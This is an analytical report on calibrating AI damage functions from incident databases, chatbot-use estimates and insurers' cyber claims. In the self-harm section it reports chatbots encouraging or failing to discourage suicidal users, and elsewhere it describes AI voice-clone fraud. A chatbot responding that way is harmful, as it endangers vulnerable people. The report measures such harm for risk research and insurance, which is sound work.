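# Calibrating AI damage functions with incident records and cyber losses

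## What a damage function is and which loss records exist

A damage function gives the expected harm at each level of a hazard. Catastrophe modellers, who estimate hurricane and earthquake losses for insurers, use damage functions to estimate repair costs from wind speed or ground shaking. Climate economists use models such as those in the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) to estimate money damages over time from changes in temperature and sea level, along with income and population. A damage function for AI uses the capability of AI systems as its input instead. Insurers could use one to price policies, and governments could use one to decide how capable a model may become before its developer must add safeguards. Calibrating the function means setting its unknown parameters so that its estimates match actual losses.

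In a simple example from the World Bank's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), a damage curve pairs sustained winds of 150 kilometres an hour with 50 percent damage. For a house that would cost $200,000 to rebuild, the expected repair bill is therefore $100,000. This figure is an average because houses that look identical can suffer different amounts of damage in the same storm, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* explains. Modellers therefore use a distribution of damage at each wind speed and plot its average.

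That curve doesn't show how often the wind will reach 150. If it does so once a century, and no other wind does any harm, the house loses $1,000 a year on average. If it does so every ten years, the average loss is $10,000 a year, even though the curve is the same. The earthquake-risk software OpenQuake also separates damage from frequency. One function gives the loss at each intensity of shaking, another gives how often each intensity occurs, and the software combines them to get the average annual loss. A forecast of total AI losses in 2028 would likewise need a damage function, a forecast of capability, and a forecast of how many people and firms will be exposed to harm. Two people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still accept the same damage function.

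The comparison with wind fails in one respect, because a hurricane ends but a level of AI capability persists, and thousands of separate frauds, break-ins and accidents happen while it lasts. An AI damage function therefore has to include the number of harmful events, which wind models calculate separately from the damage curve, and express losses in dollars per year at a given capability.

### Four factors and a worked example

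Expected annual loss is the product of four factors:

> expected annual loss = exposure × attempts per unit of exposure × chance of success × loss per success

Exposure is the number of people, firms, policies or uses that could suffer the harm in the period. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds the same product from the attacker's side, starting with the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) merges those two factors into a single yearly volume of attacks. Counting potential victims suits loss records better, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold, while no one has a full count of attackers.

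Here is the equation at two levels of capability, with invented numbers:

| | Capability level 1 | Capability level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms exposed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts per firm per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $60 million |

The expected loss per firm is $2,000 a year at level 1 and $6,000 a year at level 2. These figures are two points on the damage function.

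In the example AI acts on the middle two factors, but it may act on any of them. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider two ways AI can increase the number of attacks, by letting existing attackers do more and by drawing in people who previously lacked the skill. AI can raise the chance of success by helping an attacker past a step that used to stop them, and it can raise the loss per success, for instance by enabling a larger ransom. It can also increase exposure, since a firm that hands its customer service to an AI agent becomes open to a kind of loss it could not have suffered before. In their main calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the volume of attacks and, on some routes, the chance of success, but hold the harm per success fixed. This is a simplification, and claims data showing a rise in the average AI-assisted loss would be evidence against it. Greater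 AI capability could also lower some factors, because defenders use AI too and better fraud detection would reduce the chance of success.

The words "attempt" and "success" fit crime better than accidents. For an accident, an "attempt" is one instance of an AI system doing a task, and a "success" is an error that gets past every check and hurts somebody.

Multiplying averages can also misstate the expected loss. Suppose half the firms face 10 attempts a year and lose $50,000 per successful attempt, while the other half face 30 attempts and lose $150,000. The averages are 20 attempts and $100,000, as in the first column of the table, but multiplying them understates the expected loss by a fifth, because the firms that attract more attempts also lose more each time. Applying the equation to each group separately and adding the results avoids this error, much as Anterola and colleagues sum over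 routes of attack. This doesn't account for every link between factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more attackers may try where success is likelier, and that their model leaves this out.

### Frequency, severity, baseline and reporting probability

If thieves take 50 of a town's 1,000 bicycles each year, the frequency is 50 thefts per 1,000 bicycles a year. The severity is what one theft costs its victim, say $400. In the four-factor equation, frequency is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success, and severity is the last factor. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the same division for catastrophic AI losses, with a random number of events and a random size for each.

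Now a shop starts selling a cheap and very good bolt cutter, and thefts rise to 70. The baseline is the number of thefts that would have happened that year without the cutter. It may differ from last year's 50, because thefts might have risen anyway due to a recession or a fashion for expensive bicycles. For AI, the baseline is the loss that would occur without meaningful help from AI. If the 10,000 firms in the table would have lost $10 million a year without that help, AI accounts for $10 million of the loss at level 1 and $50 million at level 2.

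The reporting probability is the chance that an event appears in a given record. Suppose there are 70 thefts in a year and four in ten owners go to the police. The police file then contains 28 thefts. If insurers start requiring a police report before they pay, and eight in ten owners report the next year, the file doubles to 56 even if the number of thefts stays the same. Recorded AI losses could also rise without any increase in actual losses, since journalists and investigators may look harder for AI involvement as AI becomes better known.

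### What the records contain

Calibrating a damage function requires pairs of data, each consisting of a level of capability and the loss that went with it. Suppose the expected loss per firm grows by a constant multiple with each step of capability. The function then has two unknown numbers, the loss at level 1 and the multiple. The two pairs in the example are enough to calculate both ($2,000 and a multiple of three), but not to check whether the multiple is constant, so a serious calibration needs many more pairs.

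Wind modellers can pair losses with wind speeds by matching each insurance claim to the wind speed at the address. AI loss records generally record the loss but not the capability of the model involved. In a fraud case, for example, usually nobody knows which model wrote the message, so the analyst can't look up its benchmark score. A product name is of limited help because a product can change substantially under the same name. The analyst has to take the capability measure from another source, and can often match it to the loss only by date.

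Three kinds of records are available. The first is AI incident databases, which draw mainly on news reports and other public documents. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Each row is an "incident ID", which the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines as the editors' record of a specific event or traceable episode of harm or near harm. One row can include any number of articles and court filings. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. According to its *Overview and methodology*, each row is a cluster of news articles about one event, which language models label as an incident (harm occurred) or a hazard (harm could plausibly have followed). A third collection, AIAAIC, covers controversies as well as incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its rows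 from the AIID and adds ratings. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, these include the severity of harm in ten categories.

These databases could help estimate the frequency of incidents, but they count only events, not the people or uses exposed. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting the counts as comparative safety rates without an exposure figure. The databases more often record severity in rough categories than in money. The core AIID fields cover the date, developer, deployer, harmed party and system, but not the financial loss. The great advantage of these databases is that they only accept incidents involving AI.

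The second family of loss records is insurers' claims. Each insurer compiles its own, and one row is typically one claim on one policy, with the incurred loss (what the insurer has paid plus what it has set aside to pay). According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2026), the core material is the information insurers collect when they place a policy and the claims of customers who bought one, but insurers do not all record the same fields. Some claims data is pooled. The broker Aon keeps a claims database, which Pain (2023) uses in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, and large insurers formed a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, in 2021. Claims are the only family that can supply exposure, frequency and severity together, because an insurer knows how many policies produced no claim. However, they cover only those who bought insurance, and only the part of each loss between the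 retention, which the customer bears, and the policy's limit. AI is also nearly invisible in claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes most AI agent risk as "silent coverage", which means it falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that neither name nor price it.

The third family is public breach and fraud records, most of which are compiled by government bodies. Many jurisdictions require organisations that lose personal data to notify a regulator, and some regulators publish the notices. Each row is one organisation's notice, which often gives the number of people affected but seldom a cost. Fraud records come from victims' reports. In those collected by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, each row is one complaint, with whatever loss the victim states. Anterola and colleagues treat the yearly total of those losses as a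 lower bound on the real total. Both kinds of record could help estimate frequency, since official statistics on firms and population can stand in for exposure. Fraud complaints also help estimate severity in dollars, whereas breach notices mostly give it as the number of people affected.

The table shows how the records relate to the four factors. Attempts and the chance of success share a column because the records give only their product, which is frequency.

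| Record | Exposure | Attempts × chance of success | Loss per success | Is AI involvement noted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident databases | No | Count of publicly reported events | Type and rough severity of harm; seldom money | Yes, as a condition of entry |
| Insurers' claims | Yes, policies in force | Claims per policy | Yes, between retention and limit | Rarely |
| Public breach records | From outside, number of organisations | Notices per organisation | People affected; seldom money | Rarely |
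| Public fraud records | From outside, population | Complaints per person | Loss as the victim states it | Rarely |

The frequency of losses in an insurer's file depends on both the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success, but the file doesn't separate the two. It records the break-ins that worked and omits the thousands of phishing emails that a filter deleted. If AI tripled the number of attempts while better filters cut the chance of success to a third, frequency would stay the same and the file would not show AI's effect. Near-harm entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are failed attempts of a kind, but only the ones that somebody thought worth reporting. An analyst who needs to separate the number of attempts from their chance of success has to start with data from threat-monitoring firms, which track attempts and whose data insurers can buy.

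### Three difficulties

The first problem is that every family of records misses some incidents. Nobody knows what share is reported, or can assume that the share stays constant. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which runs a long-established voluntary reporting system for aviation, states that its reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. AI databases that depend on press coverage are hardly better suited to such estimates.

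The second difficulty is attributing losses to AI. The records with the best figures for financial loss rarely include whether AI was involved. The databases that do include this show that AI played a part in an event, but not what share of the loss would have been avoided without AI.

Finally, severe events are few. Insurers learned this in 1992, when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and cost them far more than past losses had led them to expect. Pain wrote in 2023 that a truly catastrophic cyber incident had yet to occur. The effect on a calibration can be large. Suppose the 10,000 firms at capability level 1 together also face a 2 percent chance each year of a single event that costs $1 billion. That adds $20 million to the expected annual loss, doubling it. A five-year record has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such event, and an analyst who calibrated to that record would miss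 half of the expected loss.

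## Counting harm from AI incident databases

AI incident databases are the natural place to start counting AI harms, because every entry involves AI. The count depends heavily on each database's method for finding events and its definition of a single event. In one case below, that choice changes the apparent growth in harm from threefold to more than 50,000-fold.

### How events reach the databases

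The AIID relies on people to submit reports, usually news articles. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Most contributors submit what they happen to read, though some run keyword alerts. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most had submitted only one. The busiest were current or former editors, so the yearly count depends partly on how much time a few people have.

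The AIID's editors accept an event if someone alleges harm or near harm. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, as Richards and colleagues note, so some entries may describe harms that never happened.

The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform, so nobody has to submit incidents. It lists near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID counts them as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard unless somebody was hurt.

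AIAAIC also works from public sources and accepts submissions. Its scope is wider, covering algorithms and automation as well as AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 1,478 of its entries. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that the AIID had 1,498 incidents in June 2026. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

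| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where reports come from | Submissions, mostly news articles | Submissions and other public sources | A news feed |
| What it includes | Alleged harms and near misses | Incidents and controversies, including non-AI algorithms | Harms, with possible future harms listed separately |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Human editors | Language models |
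| Size in 2026 | 1,498 incidents | 1,478 entries | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and get the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 60 percent of events passed each filter, fewer than one in twenty would reach the database. If journalists learned to ask about AI, and the share passing one filter rose from 60 to 90 percent, the count would rise by half with no change in harm.

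The actual increase is about that size. Incident reports in the AIID rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 (Booth 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

Some harms are also much more likely to reach the database than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can go viral within hours. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, even if it hurts far more people. To correct the database for under-reporting, an analyst therefore needs a separate reporting probability for each type of harm.

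### What counts as one event

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the number of incidents can depend on how editors choose to count them. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID records the whole affair as one incident, although an editor could reasonably have recorded one for each family. The start date is unclear because nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use, and the end date is unclear because many of the children went into foster care.

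Repeated failures are similarly hard to count. When the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, the AIID recorded the investigation as one incident because the reports didn't give enough detail to separate the crashes. Disinformation campaigns can run for years and consist of thousands of posts. Some harms have no identifiable victim. In one AIID incident, YouTube reportedly recommended election-fraud videos mostly to people who already doubted the result, and any harm was to society as a whole.

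The OECD monitor is more likely to count one event as several incidents than to merge several events into one. Its software processes news in a rolling four-day window and may treat articles published further apart as separate events. A death in March, the resulting lawsuit in June and the settlement the next year could be counted as three incidents. Its filters also let in composite stories, which describe a trend or a general danger instead of a particular event.

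Counting rows therefore tends to understate the number of victims in the AIID, where one row can cover many victims, and overstate it in the OECD data, where several rows can cover the same victim. For a damage function, the analyst has to choose the unit of harm first, such as a crash or a defrauded person, and then count those units within the rows.

### Merging the three databases

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cleaned and merged the records that all three databases held in early September 2026 for *Whose Risks Count?*. They used language models to check whether each OECD record described actual harm to which AI had contributed. They then grouped records of the same event, counting any later lawsuit or investigation as part of it. This left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 only from the OECD monitor.

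The merged total is smaller than the 9,218 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues had found in the OECD monitor alone a few months earlier. At least a third of the OECD's incidents must therefore have failed the check, duplicated another record, or dated from before 2016. Popchanovska and colleagues worked with 9,705 entries from the same three databases and left in the duplicates between them. Their total is close to 9,001 only by coincidence, since they had older, smaller downloads and counted entries instead of distinct events. (Overlap between lists is useful in itself, because statisticians can use it to estimate how many events are on no list.)

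The merge also showed that the databases' dates are unreliable. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where both dates were available, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days after. An analyst who used the database's date would often pair a harm with a newer and more capable model than the one that caused it.

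The merge was mainly meant to show what companies disclose. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must tell investors about material risks. Allmendinger and colleagues matched the incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company that had provided or used the AI system had filed reports both before and after the incident. The companies had reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7 percent.

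This figure counts only SEC filings, so it is not the reporting probability. A company that admitted a failure in a blog post still counts as not having reported it. The legal test is also whether a reasonable investor would care, and a single bad chatbot answer hardly matters to an investor in a company as large as Alphabet. Richards and colleagues used a broader measure, any official public response tagged by the AIID's editors, and still found responses to only 5.8 percent of new incidents since the tagging began in 2023.

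Both percentages also cover only incidents that had already become public, so they leave out any that only the company knows about. They do suggest that company reports contribute very little to the databases. If journalists lost interest in AI failures, the counts would fall, and company reports would not make up the difference.

The filings also covered some kinds of harm far more than others. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether a company had at least warned investors about the general type of risk, before or after the incident. Companies had done so for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. One likely reason is that harm to the public rarely costs the company anything. Such harms would also seldom lead to an insurance claim, so a damage function calibrated only to financial losses would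 largely leave them out.

### From a count to a rate: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate of harm from database counts. They looked at conversations in which people in the United States sought a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of these each year the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. A question this specific defines both the unit of harm and the exposure before counting starts.

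They first had a language model search the AIID for matching incidents and estimate how many harms each one involved. For 2024 it found two incidents, both suicides, and counted two harms. For 2025 it found 12 incidents and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

Six of the 12 incidents were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies, and three were composite stories. Almost all of the jump came from two of the composites. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

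The same database therefore gives very different growth rates. Individual cases tripled and matching incidents rose sixfold, while estimated harms rose between 5,000-fold and 55,000-fold. The OpenAI statement shouldn't have counted towards harm, because it concerned people in distress, not harmful replies. The search tool also has a rule against claiming a trend when either year has fewer than three matches, which rules out this comparison.

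The OECD monitor had the same problem on a smaller scale. It gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They treat database counts as a lower bound on true harm. This is reasonable for the individual cases if the allegations are true, but not for a figure like 110,025, which comes from composite stories.

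The main estimate uses figures on chatbot use instead of the databases. It starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, takes the 18 percent who are in the United States, and scales up for other chatbots using shares of web traffic. This gives about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot gives 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

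They then used OpenAI's published tests of its models to estimate the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. Their estimates were 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
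| Harmful conversations per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last calculation upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

Total harm rose by two-thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates suggest that chatbots became safer but people used them much more. A damage function fitted only to total harm would imply that chatbots had become more dangerous.

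Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and give it a weight of 58.6 percent. They give 9.8 percent to "escalating", in which harm per conversation rises and exposure doesn't fall, and 31.6 percent to "unclassifiable". To get these weights, they assumed with 95 percent confidence that each harm total was within a factor of two of the true value and each exposure total within a factor of 1.5, then simulated many possible sets of true values.

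With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82 percent of simulations and rises in about 14 percent. The method divides only the difference, 68 percent, between the named patterns and counts the rest as unclassifiable, so the weights differ from the shares of simulations with each outcome. This is cautious, but the error factors are rough judgements, so the decimal places mean little.

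### Testing the chatbot estimate

The estimates of harm and exposure are not independent, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share that went badly. If they overestimated the number of users by the same proportion in both years, both totals are too high, but harm per conversation doesn't change. The fall to 0.56 therefore depends almost entirely on the share of bad responses, and every figure for that share comes from OpenAI.

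OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. That would inflate the harm totals, though the ratio between the two years could still be about right. OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation.

Using one company's figures for the whole market is a bigger assumption. OpenAI's share of users fell to about 60 percent by the end of 2025, and Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. If the other companies' chatbots had not improved and had kept responding badly 60 percent of the time, there would have been roughly 5.5 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but only to about three-quarters of its earlier level, a much smaller improvement than the estimate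 based on OpenAI's figures alone.

Companion apps could differ further. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, who use apps such as Character AI heavily. An average over all users could hide a worsening trend among teenagers.

Mengesha and colleagues also applied the 0.15 percent, a single figure from October 2025, to both years. If people confided in chatbots more readily in 2025 than in 2024, exposure and total harm both grew faster than the table shows.

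Yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. Monthly estimates from the same inputs are roughly 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, 650,000 in July 2025, and 130,000 again in December 2025, when chatbots had seven times as many users as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. Analysts who want to link harm to particular models would do better to use months, or the dates on which companies changed their models.

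Finally, the estimate covers harmful conversations rather than injuries or financial losses, so it supplies the exposure and the chance of harm for the four-factor equation, but not the loss per harmful event. An analyst also can't get the reporting probability by dividing the six individual cases in the AIID by 4 million, because most harmful conversations don't end in an injury that anyone could report.

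### Why the cyberattack case had no answer

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate how many large financial firms suffer data breaches each year from attacks that use AI. The databases were of little help. The AIID had one match in the year to October 2024 and two in the following year.

Mengesha and colleagues turned to Verizon's annual breach reports, which combine cases from investigators, police, insurers and others. Between the two years, breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. Verizon didn't know the firm's size in about 70 percent of the financial cases, and its contributors change from year to year, so the fall may be noise. Verizon's figures also didn't separate the breaches that involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now involve AI, which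 leaves the question of attribution unanswered.

Exposure was even harder to estimate. The right measure is the number of attacks, including failed ones, but attackers don't report their attempts and victims often don't notice them. The number of large financial firms, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide, is easier to find but doesn't measure how often attackers try. Because neither trend could be established, Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the case, as they did with investment scams that use deepfakes.

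This is a serious gap, because malicious use is the largest category in the databases. It accounts for 3,828 (43 percent) of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compiled. For 1,706 of those, they could not identify any organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system, so there is little hope of learning how capable the system was.

### Why severity ratings are not money

A language model assigns the MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings from the AIID's reports. MIT states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that some classifications will be wrong and that trends are only indicative. Booth reported in January 2026 that researchers had not yet fully validated the tool.

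Giudici and colleagues describe the data as of June 2026. Each incident has 30 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Each of the ten types of harm, such as physical, financial or privacy harm, has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the description.

These ratings are ordinal, which means that a 4 is worse than a 3 but not by any known amount. Suppose one year has ten incidents that all have a rating of 3 for financial harm, while the next year has five with a rating of 1 and five with a rating of 5. The average is 3 in both years. Here are two invented ways to turn the ratings into money:

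| | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at rating 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss at rating 3 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss at rating 5 | $100 million | $1.5 million |
| Total loss, first year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total loss, second year | $500 million | $7.6 million |

Both scales preserve the order of the ratings, but the second year is 50 times worse than the first on scale A and milder on scale B. The average rating doesn't show which scale is right, or even whether losses rose or fell.

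A score of 1, at the low end of the scale, may often mean no harm of that type. One incident that harmed airline passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for malicious content, though it is hard to see what malicious content a plane accident would involve. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a 1, so an analyst who assigned each of them a small loss could be inventing most of the losses in the data.

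Giudici and colleagues use statistics that rely only on the order of the ratings, but these don't rank harms by importance either. Malicious content ranks first of the ten types on a measure of how far direct ratings lean towards the top of the scale, but last on a measure of how strongly incidents cluster at particular ratings. Environmental harm has the opposite result because nearly all its incidents have the same low rating.

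The ratings can still support simple counts, such as the number of incidents each year with a financial rating of at least 4. Converting them to monetary losses would require a sample of incidents with known losses at each level. Only ten incidents have a rating of 5 for direct financial harm, so the estimate would be weakest for the largest losses.

### What reporting laws will add

Reporting laws could cover incidents that journalists never hear about, but few of the reports will be public. Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide or deploy high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities once those duties take effect. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to combine or publish these reports, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves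 out many harms that most people would consider serious.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. They apply to a few frontier developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI systems. Neither requires the individual reports to be public, according to Mengesha and colleagues. These laws could give authorities early evidence about rare, severe events, but they will add little to public counts of everyday fraud, accidents and bad advice.

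McGregor, who founded the AIID, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies are unlikely to fill the gap voluntarily, because a company's written account of a harm can become evidence against it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. If courts extend this kind of liability to AI, companies may write down less about their failures just as those failures become more expensive. However, the lawsuits would leave public filings, which the AIID accepts as reports. McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path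 to federal reporting.

Crash reports for self-driving cars give an idea of what a broader reporting duty could achieve. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash counts are more reliable than the mileage estimates, although several companies may report the same crash. For the 2025 mileage, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine an industry association's estimates with two announcements by Waymo, the largest operator.

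## Reading insurers' cyber claims

Insurers' claims data include the costs and exposure figures that the incident databases lack. But the average claim in an insurer's annual report differs from the average loss, partly because some bills haven't arrived yet. Insurers also differ in which claims they count and how they allow for later costs, which helps explain why three insurers each reported a different trend for 2025.

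### From a loss to a claim

Suppose an employee of a furniture maker opens a convincing email, and attackers copy the customer files and lock the computers. Investigating the attack and restoring the systems costs $300,000. The company loses $450,000 of income while production is down and spends $150,000 on better security equipment. A year later, customers sue over the stolen data, and the lawsuit costs another $600,000. The total loss is $1.5 million.

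A loss reaches an insurer only if the company has a cyber policy, and many companies don't. According to the broker Howden's 2025 figures, cited in Stewarts' *2025 sees sharp rise in cyber insurance claims*, 41 percent of large enterprises plan to buy cyber cover for the first time within five years. Insured companies may also be better defended, because insurers ask for security measures before they sell cover. Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, credits insurers with speeding up the adoption of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. But companies that expect cyber losses have more reason to buy cover. An analyst therefore can't assume that insured and uninsured companies suffer losses at the same rate, or say with confidence which group suffers more.

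Suppose the furniture maker did buy a policy with a retention of $100,000 and a limit of $1 million. The policy excludes the new equipment and the first $50,000 of lost income, which fell within a waiting period.

| | End of the first year | After the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company so far | $900,000 | $1.5 million |
| Costs the policy doesn't cover | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Retention | $100,000 | $100,000 |
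| Amount left | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Insurer's incurred loss, after the $1 million limit | $600,000 | $1 million |

The insurer's first annual report would include this loss at $600,000 and a later report would include it at $1 million, an increase called loss development. Both figures are below the $1.5 million that the company lost.

The real gap can be wider. NetDiligence, a firm that collects claims data from many insurers, asks them for an estimate of the total cost of each incident as well as the payout. In NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), which covers incidents from 2020 to 2024, payouts came to 69 percent of the total cost for companies with less than $2 billion in annual revenue, but only 27 percent for larger ones. (NetDiligence also gives 32 percent for all companies together, which doesn't fit. Weighting the other two figures by cost gives about 48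 percent.)

*Cyber Claims in Focus 2026* (2026), from the broker Willis, gives higher figures, with insurance covering more than 95 percent of the average data breach loss and 90 percent of the average first-party loss, meaning the policyholder's own costs. It is hard to see how these shares could apply to total costs. Insurers paid about $1 billion on the roughly 5,500 claims in Willis's data. CIR Magazine's *Insurance covers majority of cyber breach losses* gives the average cost of a ransomware incident in the same data as £3.9 million (about $5.3 million), so 200 such incidents would cost more than insurers paid on all the claims. Willis may be counting only the losses that a policy was meant to cover. Scaling claims up to total losses would mean adding about 5 percent under Willis's 95 percent figure, but multiplying by 3.7 under NetDiligence's figure for large companies.

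### What retentions and limits do to a trend

Retentions and limits also distort how fast losses appear to grow. With a $100,000 retention, a loss that doubles from $150,000 to $300,000 quadruples the insurer's payment, from $50,000 to $200,000. With a $1 million limit, a loss that doubles from $2 million to $4 million doesn't change the payment. A damage function fitted to payments would therefore overstate growth in losses just above the retention and show no growth once payments reach the limit.

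Some large claims reach their policy limits. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes a business interruption claim of $5 million, the customer's limit, and At-Bay believes the real cost was much higher. Risk & Insurance's *Ransomware and Third-Party Vendors Drive Highest Cyber Insurance Losses, Willis Report Finds* (2026) describes an attack on a manufacturer that cost more than $80 million. The interruption costs alone reached the policy's limit.

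An analyst who has the individual claims and the terms of each policy can correct for this. Let S(x) be the chance that a covered loss exceeds x, and f(x) the density of losses at x, meaning how relatively likely a loss of about that size is. For a policy with retention r and limit L, each claim then counts towards the fit as follows:

> payment p, below the limit: f(p + r) ÷ S(r)
>
> payment at the limit: S(r + L) ÷ S(r)

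The analyst can calculate the covered loss exactly by adding the retention to the payment, unless the payment reached the limit. In that case the sum is only a minimum, so the furniture maker's $1 million claim means that its covered loss was at least $1.1 million. Dividing by S(r) allows for losses smaller than the retention, which never produce a payment. The analyst then chooses the loss distribution that maximizes the product of all these terms. Published reports give averages instead of individual claims, so in practice only insurers and their partners can do this.

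### Claims that cost the insurer nothing

Most claims in some portfolios lead to no payment. The insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) records an incurred loss on only 3.4 percent of the claims from the first half of 2026. Some of the others may produce a loss later, but many never will. Lawsuits over website tracking, for example, typically settle for less than the customer's retention. A claim may also be denied because the customer declined the relevant cover, as in the American Academy of Actuaries' example of a company that leaves business interruption out of its policy and then suffers an interruption.

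Insurers sometimes recover stolen money, which lowers their incurred losses. One of Resilience's customers lost a wire transfer after its finance chief joined an online meeting and heard AI clones of the voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an acquisition. The fraud worked, but Resilience recovered the full amount, so the stolen money adds nothing to its incurred losses. Recoveries also lower the average cost of a claim. The average theft in At-Bay's 2025 fraud claims was $285,000, but the average claim cost $123,000.

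Insurers report these outcomes differently. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that 64 percent of closed claims cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket. This figure isn't comparable with Resilience's, because Coalition may have paid some of those claims itself.

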